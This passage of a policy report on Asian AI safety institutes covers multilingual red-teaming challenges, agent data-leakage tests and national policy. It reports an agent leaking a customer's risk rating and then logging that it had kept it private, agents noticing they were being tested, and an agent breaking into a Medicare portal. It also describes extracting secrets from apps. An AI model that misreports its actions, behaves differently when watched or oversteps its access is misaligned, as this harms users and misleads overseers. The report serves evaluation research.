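The agent test had also shown that agents could mishandle private data without anyone attacking them. Singapore and South Korea followed up with a test of data handling, which did not aim to compare languages. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes 12 routine scenarios, six designed by each institute. The agent's tasks included preparing a new employee's handover, booking a flight and writing a public help page from internal records. Each institute built its own test environment and ran every scenario ten times with each of three models, for 720 runs in total.

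Agents were fully correct and fully safe in 15.0–58.3% of runs, depending on the model, environment and set of scenarios. They met 80–100% of the individual safety criteria, but a run with even one mistake did not count as fully correct and safe. For example, an agent that meets each of ten independent criteria 95% of the time will meet all ten in only about 60% of runs.

Agents that did a task correctly did not always handle its data safely. In one scenario, a customer with a late delivery pressed for the supplier's identity and prices. In Singapore's environment, two of the three agents met every criterion for correctness, but neither had a fully safe run. In another scenario, an agent noted that it must not reveal a customer's internal risk rating, told the customer the rating, and then recorded that it had kept the rating private.

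On Singapore's six scenarios, the best model had a perfect run 58.3% of the time in Singapore's environment and 35.0% in South Korea's. This 23-point difference is larger than most of the gaps between English and other languages in the chat test. If two countries each test their own language on their own system, they can't safely attribute a gap of that size to language.

The automated grades also warrant some caution because the same model played the user and judged the agents, and people checked only 10% of the runs. Even so, the study gives companies a better idea of ordinary office risks than a test in which every user is a criminal.

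### The first red-teaming challenge

Singapore's red-teaming challenges bring people together to look for failures in models, whereas the joint tests give every model a fixed set of tasks. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) covers the first challenge, which IMDA ran with the American nonprofit Humane Intelligence in late 2024. In November, 54 experts in fields such as linguistics and sociology came to Singapore from nine Asian countries. They tested four models for cultural stereotypes: Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1, Aya and SEA-LION, a model that the state programme AI Singapore adapted for Southeast Asia.

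Before the event, the experts chose the kinds of bias that mattered most in each country. They chose gender for China, India, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam, and race, religion and social class for Singapore and Malaysia. They also chose caste for India and physical appearance for South Korea. A test written only for American users would probably have missed some of these.

IMDA told the participants to behave like ordinary users, not attackers. They submitted 2,209 answers as biased, and trained graders accepted 1,335. In 86.1% of the accepted cases, a single prompt was enough to get a biased answer. Another 308 people took part online in December and found 1,887 more.

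Regional languages accounted for 69.4% of the accepted cases from the November event and English for 30.6%. IMDA treats this as a sign of weaker safeguards outside English, while acknowledging that the testers' language skills affected the split. A bigger problem is that these percentages are shares of all the failures, so they don't show how often the models failed in each language. There were about 926 cases in regional languages and 409 in English. If the testers had sent 2,000 prompts in regional languages and 900 in English, the models would have failed about 46% of the time in regional languages and 45% in English.

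### The 2026 challenge

The second challenge took place in January 2026, with more than 80 testers from 14 countries, ten of them in Southeast Asia and the others China, India, Japan and South Korea. Southeast Asian institutions outside Singapore, which were absent from the Singapore Consensus, therefore took part directly in this work. IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026), published in June, gives the results.

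The testers tried to extract a secret piece of text from each of seven simulated apps, first set up in English and then adapted to one regional language per country. The apps ran on SEA-LION or Google's Gemma 3, both with 27 billion parameters. IMDA sorted the attempts by the weakness they exploited and, unlike in 2024, calculated how often they succeeded:

| Weakness in the app | Success in English | Success in regional languages |
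|---|---|---|
| Failing to recognise the user's intention | 48.15% | 58.90% |
| Handling unusual text inconsistently | 21.59% | 52.54% |
| Misjudging the social or cultural setting | 37.56% | 26.26% |
| Putting the user's account of the situation above the app's rules | 46.28% | 47.25% |

GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* (2026) concludes that what works in English does not always work in regional languages. The table supports this, but less evenly than the summary suggests. Apps in regional languages were much worse at handling unusual text and somewhat worse at recognising intentions. On the last weakness, the difference was only one percentage point. The apps leaked less often in regional languages on social and cultural settings, where one might expect English training to help least.

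The regional figures are averages across countries, so a country with few attempts may have counted as much as one with many. IMDA does not give the number of attempts behind each percentage. The testers also adjusted their approach as they went, so the rates partly measure the testers' skill.

The weaknesses also appeared to differ between regional languages, so fixing a product in one language may not fix it in another. Vietnamese testers solved their easy challenges within 30 minutes, but their approach worked much less well on apps in other regional languages, such as Malay.

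### One app in English and Khmer

IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), a first account from February, describes one participant who attacked the same app in English and Khmer. The participant extracted the secret from the English version after 1.09 hours and 58 techniques, and from the Khmer version immediately, with the first technique.

This pair shows that the Khmer app could leak its secret in response to a very simple request. A company about to launch such an app in Cambodia would have enough reason to delay and investigate. But the pair does not show how often the app leaked in either language, so it cannot establish that the app was 58 times less safe in Khmer.

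Chance is one reason. Suppose the app was equally safe in both languages and leaked on average once in 58 attempts. The probability of needing at least 58 attempts in English and only one in Khmer would then be about 0.6%. If IMDA had chosen this participant and app in advance, chance would be an unlikely explanation. But 80 testers with seven apps each produce up to 560 such pairs, and if all the apps leaked at that rate, three or four pairs would differ this much by chance. Most of the apps leaked much more readily, so the real number would be lower, but a pair picked afterwards for being striking is still weak evidence.

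The two attempts may not have been comparable either. In the February account, the English attack relied on a complicated argument and the Khmer one on a simple question, but IMDA's June report says the participant used the same general prompt in both languages. The challenges were also the same in both parts of the event, so someone who had spent an hour on the English version would start the Khmer version knowing a lot about the app.

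Another reason for doubt is that, in a demonstration described in the June report, the same Khmer prompt failed against an app and then succeeded after the organisers changed only the secret text. The app, BabyGPT, appears to be the one used in the English–Khmer comparison. It was an easy challenge with built-in instructions to trust the user and not worry about security, and a bank's chatbot should have stronger protection.

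A fairer experiment would give both versions equivalent prompts several hundred times, each time in a new conversation, and compare the leak rates. It would need nearly 400 runs in each language to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 50%. With 50 runs in each, it would usually miss a difference of that size.

### What newer models might change

Most of the models in these studies are small or have since been replaced. Stronger models may have a smaller gap between languages, as the closed models in *S-Eval* did. In South Korea's additional runs for the network's agent test, larger models usually passed more often than smaller ones. The published results are therefore weak evidence of how safely a frontier model from late 2026 behaves in Khmer.

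Tests of small open-weight models have practical value because a local company may choose such a model for its price or its ability in a regional language. AI Singapore developed SEA-LION for this market. Many users in the region may therefore use a small open-weight model before they pay for a frontier one.

*IndicSafe* (2026) tested each of ten models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4, with 6,000 prompts across 12 South Asian languages. It used about 500 prompts per language, more than three times as many as the network's agent test.

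More prompts won't help if models can detect that they are being tested. Neo Research found that DeepSeek V4 Pro sometimes did, and in the network's agent test, some agents wrote in English that they were in a simulation. If a model detects tests more readily in English than in Tamil, and behaves better when it does, it will look safer in English than it is. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* addresses this by varying both the language and the signs that a prompt is a test, using 199 harmful prompts in English and five Indian languages.

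### Whether developers have changed anything

Vij and colleagues advise developers to train and test their models on material originally written in the languages they support. IMDA's June report recommends separate safety training for each language, native-speaking reviewers and repeated tests of the same prompt. Neither report records a developer making a change because of the findings, though developers may have done so privately. Google and AI Singapore had a good opportunity to learn from the 2026 challenge because they both supported it.

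Outsiders would struggle to detect the effect anyway. A later version of Gemma might be safer in Khmer because Google studied the challenge or because it trained the model on more Khmer text. Vij and colleagues also keep the two models' scores anonymous. This probably makes companies more willing to cooperate, but customers can't tell which developer had the weaker model and ask what it has fixed.

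So far the tests have visibly changed how the institutes themselves work. The agent test used lessons from the chat test, and the agent test's findings led to the Singapore–South Korea study. In July 2026 the network met in Seoul and completed its first guidance for outside evaluators, which covers choosing test sets and making results comparable. The Singapore AISI has also written about testing whole AI systems instead of just the models inside them.

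Repeating the same tests on each new version of a model would show progress more clearly. The network has already put its chat test in Moonshot for anyone to use, but developers could train their models on the prompts. The institutes could guard against this by keeping some prompts private. They would then need native speakers to write new prompts and grade the answers every time, and IMDA already describes human testing and grading as very resource-intensive.

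## State institutes in Japan, South Korea, Australia and India

The state institutes that take part in the joint tests differ greatly in what they can do alone. Japan's institute has received a lot of new funding, but in the spring of 2026 it could not evaluate a model by itself. South Korea's had tested 42 models by August 2026, all after release. Australia and India have newer institutes, and India's is a network of universities and other partners around a small centre.

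| | Japan | South Korea | Australia | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Opened February 2024 | Opened November 2024 | Announced November 2025 | Announced January 2025 |
| Form | Office inside a government IT agency | Institute inside a state-funded research laboratory | Unit inside the federal industry department | Central office with universities and other partners |
| Main work | Guides for business and a free testing tool (to March 2026) | Tests of 42 released models (to August 2026) | Testing AI and advising regulators (as planned in 2025) | Research projects at partner institutions |
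| In the international network (July 2026) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

### Japan: an office inside an IT agency

Japan's prime minister, Fumio Kishida, ordered an institute to be set up in December 2023, a month after Britain's AI safety summit, and it opened in February 2024. The Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), which the economy ministry and the Digital Agency oversee, hosts it. Twelve ministries and agencies and five state research bodies also take part, according to Japan AISI's *Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI)* (2026). A council under the Cabinet Office sets policy, and a steering committee under the institute's director reviews projects. The director, Akiko Murakami, is also group chief data officer at the insurer Sompo, so she presumably runs the institute part-time.

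Most of Japan AISI's output is guidance for companies. Its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) lists guides to evaluation, red-teaming, data quality, handling AI incidents and appointing a chief AI officer. The range is wide partly because the institute defines AI safety to include fairness, privacy and transparency.

In September 2025 the institute released a free testing tool, the AI Safety Evaluation Environment, with its source code and test data. About ten companies then joined a task force to improve it. The tool helps a company check a product against the institute's guides. The criteria include whether the product stays stable when given garbled or hostile input and whether its owner keeps a proper history of its data (Japan AISI, 2026). These checks are useful for a product such as a bank's chatbot, but they would not establish how much a new frontier model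 could help a hacker. The institute now wants to build a separate facility for testing frontier models, which is easy to confuse with this tool because of the tool's name.

### Japan has more money but few more people

The institute received ¥380 million in the supplementary budget for the 2024 fiscal year and ¥8.8 billion (about US$56 million) in the one for 2025, a 23-fold increase. By comparison, Mint's *AI oversight* puts the British institute's annual budget at about £66 million (roughly US$88 million). But supplementary budgets are one-off additions to regular spending, so an office can't safely rely on them to hire people for ten years.

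Japan's Cabinet Office's *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), a draft plan for strengthening the institute, divides the ¥8.8 billion among four uses without giving the split:

- methods for testing AI output, mainly in Japanese, for companies to use
- guidelines and checking tools for AI agents
- research at a state industrial laboratory on the safety of robots that work alongside people
- a study of how to test frontier models, agents and robots before release, including steps towards a dedicated facility

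Only the last of these clearly covers frontier models, and it funds a study and preparations that may or may not lead to a working laboratory.

In December 2025, the ruling party's AI committee put the institute's staff at 30 and called for 60. The same day, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told ministers to aim for about 200, to match Britain. By April 2026 the institute still had only 31 people, including some who also held posts at IPA or RIKEN, a state research institute. The Cabinet Office's roadmap plans for 60 staff in fiscal 2026 and 100 by fiscal 2028, but gives no date for reaching 200.

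"British scale" is a vague target because published headcounts differ. The Cabinet Office counts more than 200 people at the British institute, 90 of them specialists, while a New York Times article in The Indian Express reports roughly 100 employees. The smaller number may leave out support staff. If Japan reached 200 mainly by adding coordinators and administrators, it would still have far fewer people able to test a model than the British institute.

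In early 2026 the Cabinet Office began asking ministries to lend the institute staff for one or two years each. It planned 13 secondments: five people to work on guidelines and certification for particular industries, three on AI security and national security, three on running the office, one on foreign partners and one on surveying how people use AI. If they stay for 18 months on average, the institute will have to replace nearly nine a year to stay the same size. A secondee from the health ministry can improve an industry guide by explaining how hospitals buy software, but someone who needs six months to learn how to test a model may leave a year later.

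Japan AISI attributes its difficulty hiring to a general shortage of AI specialists and the limits on civil servants' pay. The ruling party's committee wanted the institute to be free to pay more than the civil service does. Higher pay could improve its technical ability more than another round of secondments, because the people it most needs can easily find better-paid work elsewhere.

### Has the Japanese institute evaluated a frontier model?

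Koskinen, who wants the state to support volunteer groups, wrote in 2026 that the institute had published no evaluations of frontier models. The best evidence comes from the Cabinet Office, which had little reason to make the government's own institute look weak. It concluded in April that the institute lacked the staff and resources to build its own evaluation tools or carry out evaluations. The institute also did not check models for hidden backdoors or for signs that someone had designed them to sway people's opinions.

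The Cabinet Office also found that the safety institute had published other people's work under its own name. Japan's National Institute of Informatics had made a Japanese safety data set that the safety institute passed on to other countries. NEC and other contractors had built a tool that automatically checks a model for harmful output. Using outside work is fine, but an institute that only commissions a test may not know when to distrust the result.

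Koskinen's claim was accurate at least up to April 2026. Japan's role in the network's joint tests doesn't really contradict it, because although Japan helped lead the multilingual test, the models were open-weight and the Singapore AISI ran the prompts.

*Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), issued by the Cabinet Office in July, gave the institute the more ambitious task of proactively evaluating powerful frontier models, including their hacking ability, to prevent threats to national security. The plan promises more technical staff and better testing facilities. It also calls for a way to make sure that ministries act on the evaluation results.

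Work on the facility has started. Ajay, a research engineer at a Tokyo AI governance start-up, says his company has a contract with the institute and the Cabinet Office to build an environment for evaluating frontier models. The company is also working out how Japan could safely test models as capable as Mythos. Ajay had spent about two months on the project and has an obvious interest in presenting it as important, but he also faults Japan's government, which he thinks has failed to choose a speciality, whereas Singapore has chosen verification and independent testing.

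Japan can pay for the computers and tests that such a facility needs, but it still depends on developers for access to their models. The institute signed a memorandum with Anthropic in October 2025. Its main points are sharing information about evaluation, developing tools and benchmarks, and discussing where the technology is going. They do not include early access to models, and the institute did not receive Mythos for testing when Anthropic announced it less than six months later.

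Under the April plan, the institute is expected to evaluate new products from companies that have signed such memoranda, so the government evidently hopes that these agreements will lead to access. The roadmap schedules the evaluations, on subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, for the period up to the 2028 fiscal year. Some of the results may never be published, because the Cabinet Office wants to use security clearances to protect the institute's information. A lack of published evaluations will now be weaker evidence that the institute has done none.

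### Does it give grants?

Koskinen also says that the institute runs no grant programmes and that only its industry partners can benefit from its budget. The spending plans broadly support this. METI's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (2026), the economy ministry's plan for part of the supplementary budget, shows the money going from the Cabinet Office to the ministry, then to IPA as an operating grant, and then to private companies as payment for commissioned work.

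The ministry specified the products in advance. For agents, it wanted one guide and one tool for testing their particular risks. For benchmarks, it wanted three data sets, one evaluation program and a scheme for certifying AI systems. A company that wins a contract can use public money for useful safety work, but it has to deliver what the ministry ordered, whereas a research grant lets someone propose a question the ministry hasn't thought of. A researcher who wanted to study why models behave differently when they notice they are being tested would have trouble fitting that into the order for agents.

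### What the law lets Japan do

Japan's AI Act has been fully in force since 1 September 2025, according to the Cabinet Office's *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律（ＡＩ法）*. The act gives the government little power over developers. The government can investigate harmful uses of AI and offer guidance and advice, but the law contains no penalties. The institute plans to give technical support to these investigations, for instance into deepfakes and copyright infringement.

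This may change. On 11 November 2026, a Cabinet Office working group discussed a draft that would require companies to take safety measures for AI above a certain level of performance, report to the government and follow its recommendations. Companies that did not comply would face orders and penalties. This account comes from *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026), a report on the little-known news site 日本時事新聞, and the draft is still far from becoming law.

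If such a law also required companies to provide models for testing, it would matter more to the institute than another budget increase. Even Britain has no such rule. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the British institute depends on the leading companies' goodwill, and they consider its access to unreleased models under threat. Japan would have trouble enforcing a rule against a company that keeps its model in California, but its market is much larger than Singapore's, so a developer would be more reluctant to give it up.

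### South Korea: tests every six months

South Korea's institute, Korea AISI, opened in November 2024 inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a large government-funded laboratory. It has an evaluation office, a research laboratory, and an office for policy and foreign partners. Its legal basis is firmer than the Japanese institute's because the AI Basic Act, in effect since January 2026, provides for it by name, according to the OECD.

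Korea AISI studies some of the most severe risks from AI. Its *AI Safety Assessment* gives as examples models that could help someone make or obtain chemical or biological weapons, and models that could evade human oversight. The institute's first published evaluation of a domestic model was more modest. MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* reports that the testers used South Korea's own tools to evaluate Kanana Essence 1.5, a model that handles several types of input, such as text and images.

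By August 2026 the institute had evaluated 42 Korean and foreign models, some of them for their ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to science ministry figures reported in Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?* (2026). That is about two models a month since the institute opened, an impressive rate for a new body. The rate suggests that most of the evaluations were fairly standard sets of tests, because only a large team could spend weeks trying to draw out each model's worst behaviour and still test two a month.

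The most distinctive part of its work is a regular cycle of tests on models from a national competition. The government wants South Korea to have strong AI models of its own, and it supports groups of companies that compete to build them. The cycle works roughly like this:

1. Each team trains a model from scratch, using its own architecture and data, and must be free to use it without a foreign company's permission.
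2. At the end of a round, evaluators score the models on ability, practical use and contribution to the Korean AI industry, among other things.
3. The safety institute tests every model for both performance and safety.
4. The government drops some teams, and the rest improve their models for the next round.

Ajay quotes a speaker for the Korean institute who gave the six-month interval and thought that very few other institutes ran evaluations on a fixed cycle. The competition's timetable roughly fits that interval. The first round eliminated two of the five teams in January 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026). Four teams took part in the second round, and the results followed in August.

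The competition's scores measure ability more than safety. In August the best team received 11.9 of 25 points for its result on an international index of AI performance, and the average was 9.48, according to Money Today (2026). Safety was one of seven subjects in a separate Korean benchmark, alongside mathematics, knowledge, long texts, reliability, Korean and following instructions. If all seven counted equally, safety would account for about 14% of that benchmark, and a team with an unsafe model could offset the lost points with better mathematics unless the rules also set a minimum score for safety.

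Repeated tests can reveal changes that a single evaluation would miss. If a team's second model is better at hacking but no better at refusing to help hackers, the institute can see the gap growing and tell the developer. But the teams know when the next test is coming and roughly what it will include, so they can prepare for it. A company may also release several versions in the six months between rounds, so a good result in January is weak evidence about the version that customers are using in June.

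The more serious weakness is that none of the 42 evaluations took place before release, even for Korean models. The government may struggle to get an unreleased model from OpenAI, but it supports the teams in its own competition and can set conditions for them. It could require each team to submit its model for safety testing a month before launch and fix any serious faults before releasing it. This would not require a new law or a foreign company's cooperation, and it would be especially useful for open-weight models, which can't be recalled once released.

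### Australia: after the Medicare breach

Australia joined the international network in 2024, a year before it announced an institute, so Australians worked on the 2025 joint tests without one. The government placed the new institute in the industry department and asked it to test AI systems, track their risks and advise ministers and regulators. Existing regulators remain responsible for enforcement, so the institute's findings have an effect only if a regulator uses them.

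Australia has plenty of researchers for such an institute to work with. It is among the ten largest producers of AI safety articles in the Emerging Technology Observatory's count, and its articles received the most citations on average of the ten. A unit inside a government department can give these academics confidential information about how AI has failed in public services, which a university usually cannot. But if the unit hires many of them full-time, universities will have fewer people to train new researchers.

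In 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Testing models shortly before release would not have prevented the breach, because the agent was experimental and still in development when it caused harm. This makes the case a good test of what the institute should be for. To handle such cases, Australia needs companies to report incidents quickly and hand over the agent's logs, and it needs people who can work out from the logs what the agent was trying to do. Public agencies also have to make their systems harder to break into, which is mostly ordinary cybersecurity.

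An institute could still help by testing how agents behave around government websites and telling other agencies what to look for. Japan's July plan moves in this direction by giving its institute the job of collecting and sharing information about incidents as well as testing models. For a country that builds no frontier models, investigating incidents well may be a more realistic aim than getting early access to every new model.

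### India: an institute spread over universities

India announced its institute in January 2025 as part of the IndiaAI Mission, the government's main AI programme. The institute has a hub-and-spoke design, in which a central office sets the direction and universities, research institutes and companies take on projects. The projects cover subjects such as machine unlearning, reducing bias, protecting privacy and auditing algorithms. The Mission had chosen some of these projects before it announced the institute, much as Singapore's institute inherited its first projects from an existing research centre.

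The design suits a country with many good engineering schools across different cities and language regions. A professor in Jodhpur can work on machine unlearning without moving to Delhi, and their doctoral students learn the subject at the same time. India also avoids spending years building a new laboratory. If a project fails, the hub can stop funding it without closing an institute.

The hardest task for an institute made up of partner organisations is combining their work into a coherent programme. Japan AISI, which describes itself as a virtual organisation and relies on five partner bodies, already has this problem. It says that the people involved work under different rules for handling information and that its many layers of governance make quick decisions difficult. The Cabinet Office adds that the institute has failed to direct the national laboratories' safety research and only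 uses what they produce. India's hub has more partners, including private ones, and is likely to face similar difficulties.

Ajay names India as another Asian country without a clear strategy for AI safety. He gives no evidence about India, although he has done field-building there. India has been active in diplomacy. It hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, where the international network held its fifth meeting and released a document on what its members agree on about evaluation. India is not a member of the network, which is unfortunate for both sides, since the joint tests could use more Hindi and Telugu speakers.

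### Which design works best

The April plan from Japan's Cabinet Office sorts the world's institutes into three groups. Britain and the United States build their own capacity to test models, the European Union relies on law, and Singapore, Canada and South Korea work through open tools and their research communities. Japan wants to combine the best of all three. That is ambitious for an institute of 31 people, and experts whom the Cabinet Office consulted advised it to set priorities that match the institute's resources and timetable.

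A research laboratory or university has an advantage in hiring over an ordinary government office. South Korea's institute is based among engineers who already do research, and Singapore's university centre can recruit doctoral students and let them publish. Still, a government office can hire well if it has interesting work and flexible rules. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the British institute with attracting top technical people even though it pays less than private companies. Part of the attraction is surely the chance to test models that almost nobody else has seen. Japan's institute cannot offer that yet, which makes hiring harder, and its lack of experts gives companies less reason to grant it access to their models.

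A distributed network avoids the hiring problem because its researchers keep their existing jobs. This suits developing methods over several years, but works badly for testing a dangerous unreleased model that a company offers for two weeks. Researchers would have to set aside their other work, and the model couldn't safely be sent to a dozen campuses. India would need at least one secure site with full-time staff for such tests, even if its universities did everything else.

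None of the designs guarantees independence. Korea AISI's *Creating a Better Future with Safe and Trustworthy AI* includes helping Korean AI companies compete and expand abroad in the institute's mission, but the institute also has to judge the safety of their models. The Cabinet Office's statement of purpose for the Japanese institute refers to making Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. Staff on loan from ministries will return to them and may hesitate to embarrass a future boss. University researchers have more freedom to publish unwelcome results, though having to apply for grants limits that freedom. The most practical protection in any of these designs would be a rule, agreed before a test begins, that the institute publishes its findings after the developer has had a set time to fix the problem.

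**Openness to outside researchers** depends more on how an institute spends its money than on who hosts it. Under India's design, academics do the work from the start. In Japan, more than 30 organisations have joined the institute's working groups on subjects such as robots and health care, and anyone can use its testing tool for free. But the groups consist mostly of companies, and Koskinen says that AI Safety Tokyo's collaboration with the institute is mostly limited to running events together. For an independent researcher in Tokyo, the surest way to work on the state's frontier testing is probably to get a job with one of its contractors, as Ajay did. The Cabinet Office wants the institute to become a place where researchers can easily contribute and advance their careers. A simple way to start would be to offer paid visiting posts of six months or a year to people not backed by a company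 or ministry.

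## Nonprofit groups, legislators and ASEAN in the rest of Southeast Asia

Most of Southeast Asia uses frontier AI without building it. Until Malaysia announced a safety institute in 2026, Singapore was the only country in the region known for having one. A small nonprofit in Manila can explain AI to legislators, though it has no unreleased model to test and no local developer to persuade. ASEAN (2024) reported that officials from Indonesia's communications ministry and MyDigital, a Malaysian government body, named a lack of technical capacity within governments as one obstacle to regulating AI.

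A legislative committee can get some of that expertise for free by inviting outsiders to speak. A nonprofit competes with the companies and universities that also send people, but it doesn't need votes or money to take part. It needs someone who can read a draft clause, explain what is wrong with it and suggest a better one.

### Forty-seven bills in the Philippines

By October 2025, Philippine President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. had approved a national AI strategy, and four congressmen were calling for a regulatory framework to support it, according to Manila Bulletin's *Bicol solons back PBBM's call for AI regulatory framework* (2025). Rappler's *How AI governance is taking shape in the Philippines* (2026) reports about 40 AI bills in the House of Representatives and seven in the Senate.

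The bills differ on basic questions, such as who should regulate AI. Romualdez, Acidre and Romualdez, in *HB 00013*, proposed a council to guide policy, a board to regulate the use of AI and a national research centre. Salceda, in *House Bill No. 57*, proposed a national AI code and a new bureau inside the information and communications technology department. Somebody has to turn these into one law, which happens roughly like this:

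1. A House committee discusses the bills and invites outside experts, called resource persons.
2. A technical working group merges the bills into a single text, the substitute bill.
3. Resource persons comment on that text and propose changes.
4. The committee sends the result to the full House. The Senate must also pass a bill, and the two chambers settle any differences before the text goes to the president.

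Outsiders probably have most influence in the second and third steps, when the wording is still open and few voters are paying attention. It helps to bring finished text. At a hearing in March 2026, Ebinezer Florano of the University of the Philippines' Center for Integrative and Development Studies (UP CIDS) presented a policy brief with draft provisions attached (UP CIDS, 2026). The provisions covered people's right to an explanation of automated decisions, ways to seek redress, four tiers of risk and a national AI commission.

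### What SAIPH and AI4PH did

Two small groups, Safe AI Philippines (SAIPH) and AI4PH, took part in the same process. SAIPH works on the technical side of AI governance, and AI4PH advises on AI policy, critical infrastructure and the effects of AI on jobs. Ajay, the Tokyo research engineer, gives the fullest account of their work in Congress, and he admires both groups.

According to this account, the working group recognised three SAIPH members as experts and invited them to speak at its earlier meetings. Lenz Dagohoy, who represented AI4PH, was also one of the experts and may have been one of those three. SAIPH spoke again on 13 July 2026. It proposed that Congress create an AI Resilience Institute to audit systems and set technical standards, that the planned AI commission give priority to diplomacy, and that the law protect employees who report dangers at companies that use AI.

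The last proposal suits a country that imports its AI. A Philippine regulator would struggle to make a Californian company change a model, but it can investigate a bank in Manila that has installed one, and the bank's staff may be the first to notice a problem.

Yanro Ferrer, a legislative researcher in the House, had taken SAIPH's first AI Governance Accelerator course. Ajay credits him with bringing the phrase "catastrophic risks of AI" into the congressional record for the first time, through House Resolution 971, which sought safety standards and ways to assess and oversee risks. A resolution of one chamber can express a view or start an inquiry, but it can't impose standards on companies.

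Only part of this story has independent support. UP CIDS's *DSPPP submits policy brief on AI governance to House of Representatives* (2026) confirms that the working group held its second meeting on 13 July, with Representative Javier Miguel Lopez Benitez in the chair. It doesn't mention SAIPH, but that means little because the notice is about the centre's own contribution. The other steps, including Ferrer's role in the resolution, are known only from Ajay. The claim that nobody in Congress had used the phrase before is especially hard to verify because someone would have to search years of debates and committee papers.

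None of the proposals had become law by the July meeting, where participants were still discussing the substitute bill. Florano presented the results of a poll at a forum with 138 participants. About half (51%) favoured a commission, but they split over whether it should belong to the technology department (39%), the science department (35%) or the president's office (17%). SAIPH was proposing another institution while there was still no agreement on where to place the commission.

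An invitation to speak is an achievement for a small group, but it isn't yet influence over the law. SAIPH will have a good claim to such influence if the substitute bill includes the institute or the protection for whistleblowers. The institute would matter most for research capacity because it could create permanent, publicly funded jobs, provided that Congress funded it every year. The UP CIDS brief also asks for funding over several years.

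### Call centres and enforceable law

AI Safety Diliman, a group in Quezon City, also trains people in AI governance. Its first AI Governance Accelerator cohort was due to present its work on 24 May 2026. The course has the same name as the one Ajay attributes to SAIPH, so the two groups may have run it together, but neither account explains the connection. If it is the same course, the cohort was due to present only seven weeks before the July meeting, so Ferrer may well have worked in the House before he enrolled. Teaching someone who already works there is much quicker than training a newcomer and waiting for a legislator to hire them.

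Manila Bulletin's *Philippine researchers push for contextual AI governance* (2026), published three days before the event, describes three projects:

- **Political answers.** Researchers asked language models about the impeachment of Sara Duterte, the country's vice president, to see whether the models took sides, avoided the subject or changed their answers with the wording and language of the question.
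- **Call centres and other outsourced work.** A series of workshops looked at how AI changes workers' tasks, productivity targets and monitoring, and asked the workers how companies should manage it.
- **Enforceable law.** A legal project examined how a country that mostly consumes frontier AI could turn general safety principles into binding rules, including rules for risks that cross borders.

The Diliman projects start from the people and institutions affected by AI, rather than from a model and the severe harm it could do, as research on frontier models usually does. The organisers argue that debates about AI governance need to consider local conditions as well as technical questions.

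This arguably widens the field. Okolo and Raji note that critics of copying European AI law elsewhere worry that it won't match local needs or a government's ability to enforce it, so someone has to work out which rules a Philippine agency could apply. Research on jobs may also get a safety group a hearing, because a legislator who cares about call centres may listen to advice on cyberattacks from someone who has already been useful on call centres. Some of the bills already provide separation pay for workers who lose their jobs to AI, according to an article on the website of MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange.

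The opposing worry is that the term "AI safety" will lose its specific meaning. Labour economists and unions can study workplace monitoring without a safety group's help, while very few people in the Philippines study severe risks. A donor who counts everyone on the course as a safety researcher would overestimate the country's ability to test a dangerous model. Attention in Congress is limited too. In March, most speakers seemed to agree on risk tiers, redress and the right to an explanation, all of which mainly concern ordinary uses of AI.

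The Diliman projects, especially the legal one, seem on balance to widen the field, but donors should count them separately from research on frontier models. A law student in Quezon City probably would not otherwise have tested whether models can help make biological weapons, so a course on AI law takes no researcher away from the field and may add a competent regulator. The same student could later need that knowledge to draft rules on severe risks. However, a grant spent on workshops with call-centre workers can't also pay a technical researcher. The Philippines has some technical training, through WhiteBox Research in Manila.

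### AI Safety Asia's crisis session

AI Safety Asia (AISA), a nonprofit that started in 2024, works mainly with officials and policy specialists across Asia, organising meetings, doing research and training people. AI Safety Asia (2026) says it has engaged more than 2,000 AI governance professionals in 16 countries, but "engaged" could mean anything from a long course to one online talk. In the same statement, AISA emphasises research rooted in the region and structured peer learning, but it doesn't name a study or say how many officials completed a course.

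Its most closely documented project is a session on AI crises at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026. The session was based on the sensible idea that officials need to know before a crisis whom to call and whose technical judgement to trust. A fake video could damage relations between two countries before either government had checked it, and an AI-assisted cyberattack could spread across several countries within hours.

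AI Safety Asia (AISA) set unusually clear goals in *AI Crisis Convening at India AI Impact Summit 2026*, its successful application for a US$100,000 grant. It planned to hold a ministerial-level session, circulate a private memo within ten working days and arrange two or three follow-up calls with interested governments. It would consider the project a success if governments or institutions were helping to design three or four concrete proposals, at least one with a senior decision-maker's support.

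The session on 17 February was a closed 55-minute meeting, according to the registration form, AI Safety Asia's *AI Crisis Diplomacy*. AISA planned a keynote, three short talks and some responses, so it was more a panel discussion about crises than an exercise. In a proper exercise, officials would receive conflicting information and have to decide what to do, and the organisers would record where communication failed. There was no time for that in 55 minutes with several speakers.

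The speakers included Stuart Russell of Berkeley, former Taiwanese digital minister Audrey Tang, and Lee Wan Sie of IMDA. The application listed Nezar Patria, Indonesia's deputy digital minister, as a confirmed speaker, but AISA did not name him in its later account, and none of the speakers it named was a serving minister.

That account, published on 2 March, gives no sign that AISA had met its goals. It describes the discussion and argues that the people who evaluate AI in different countries need direct working channels, but it mentions no proposal under development and no government commitment. It came out less than two weeks after the session, when the follow-up calls may still have been going on, and the memo was never meant to be public. AISA seems to have brought useful people together but has not yet shown that any government changed its plans as a result. Donors would have learned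 much more from a short list of the proposals, even one that didn't name the governments, than they did from the list of speakers.

### ASEAN's guide and its safety network

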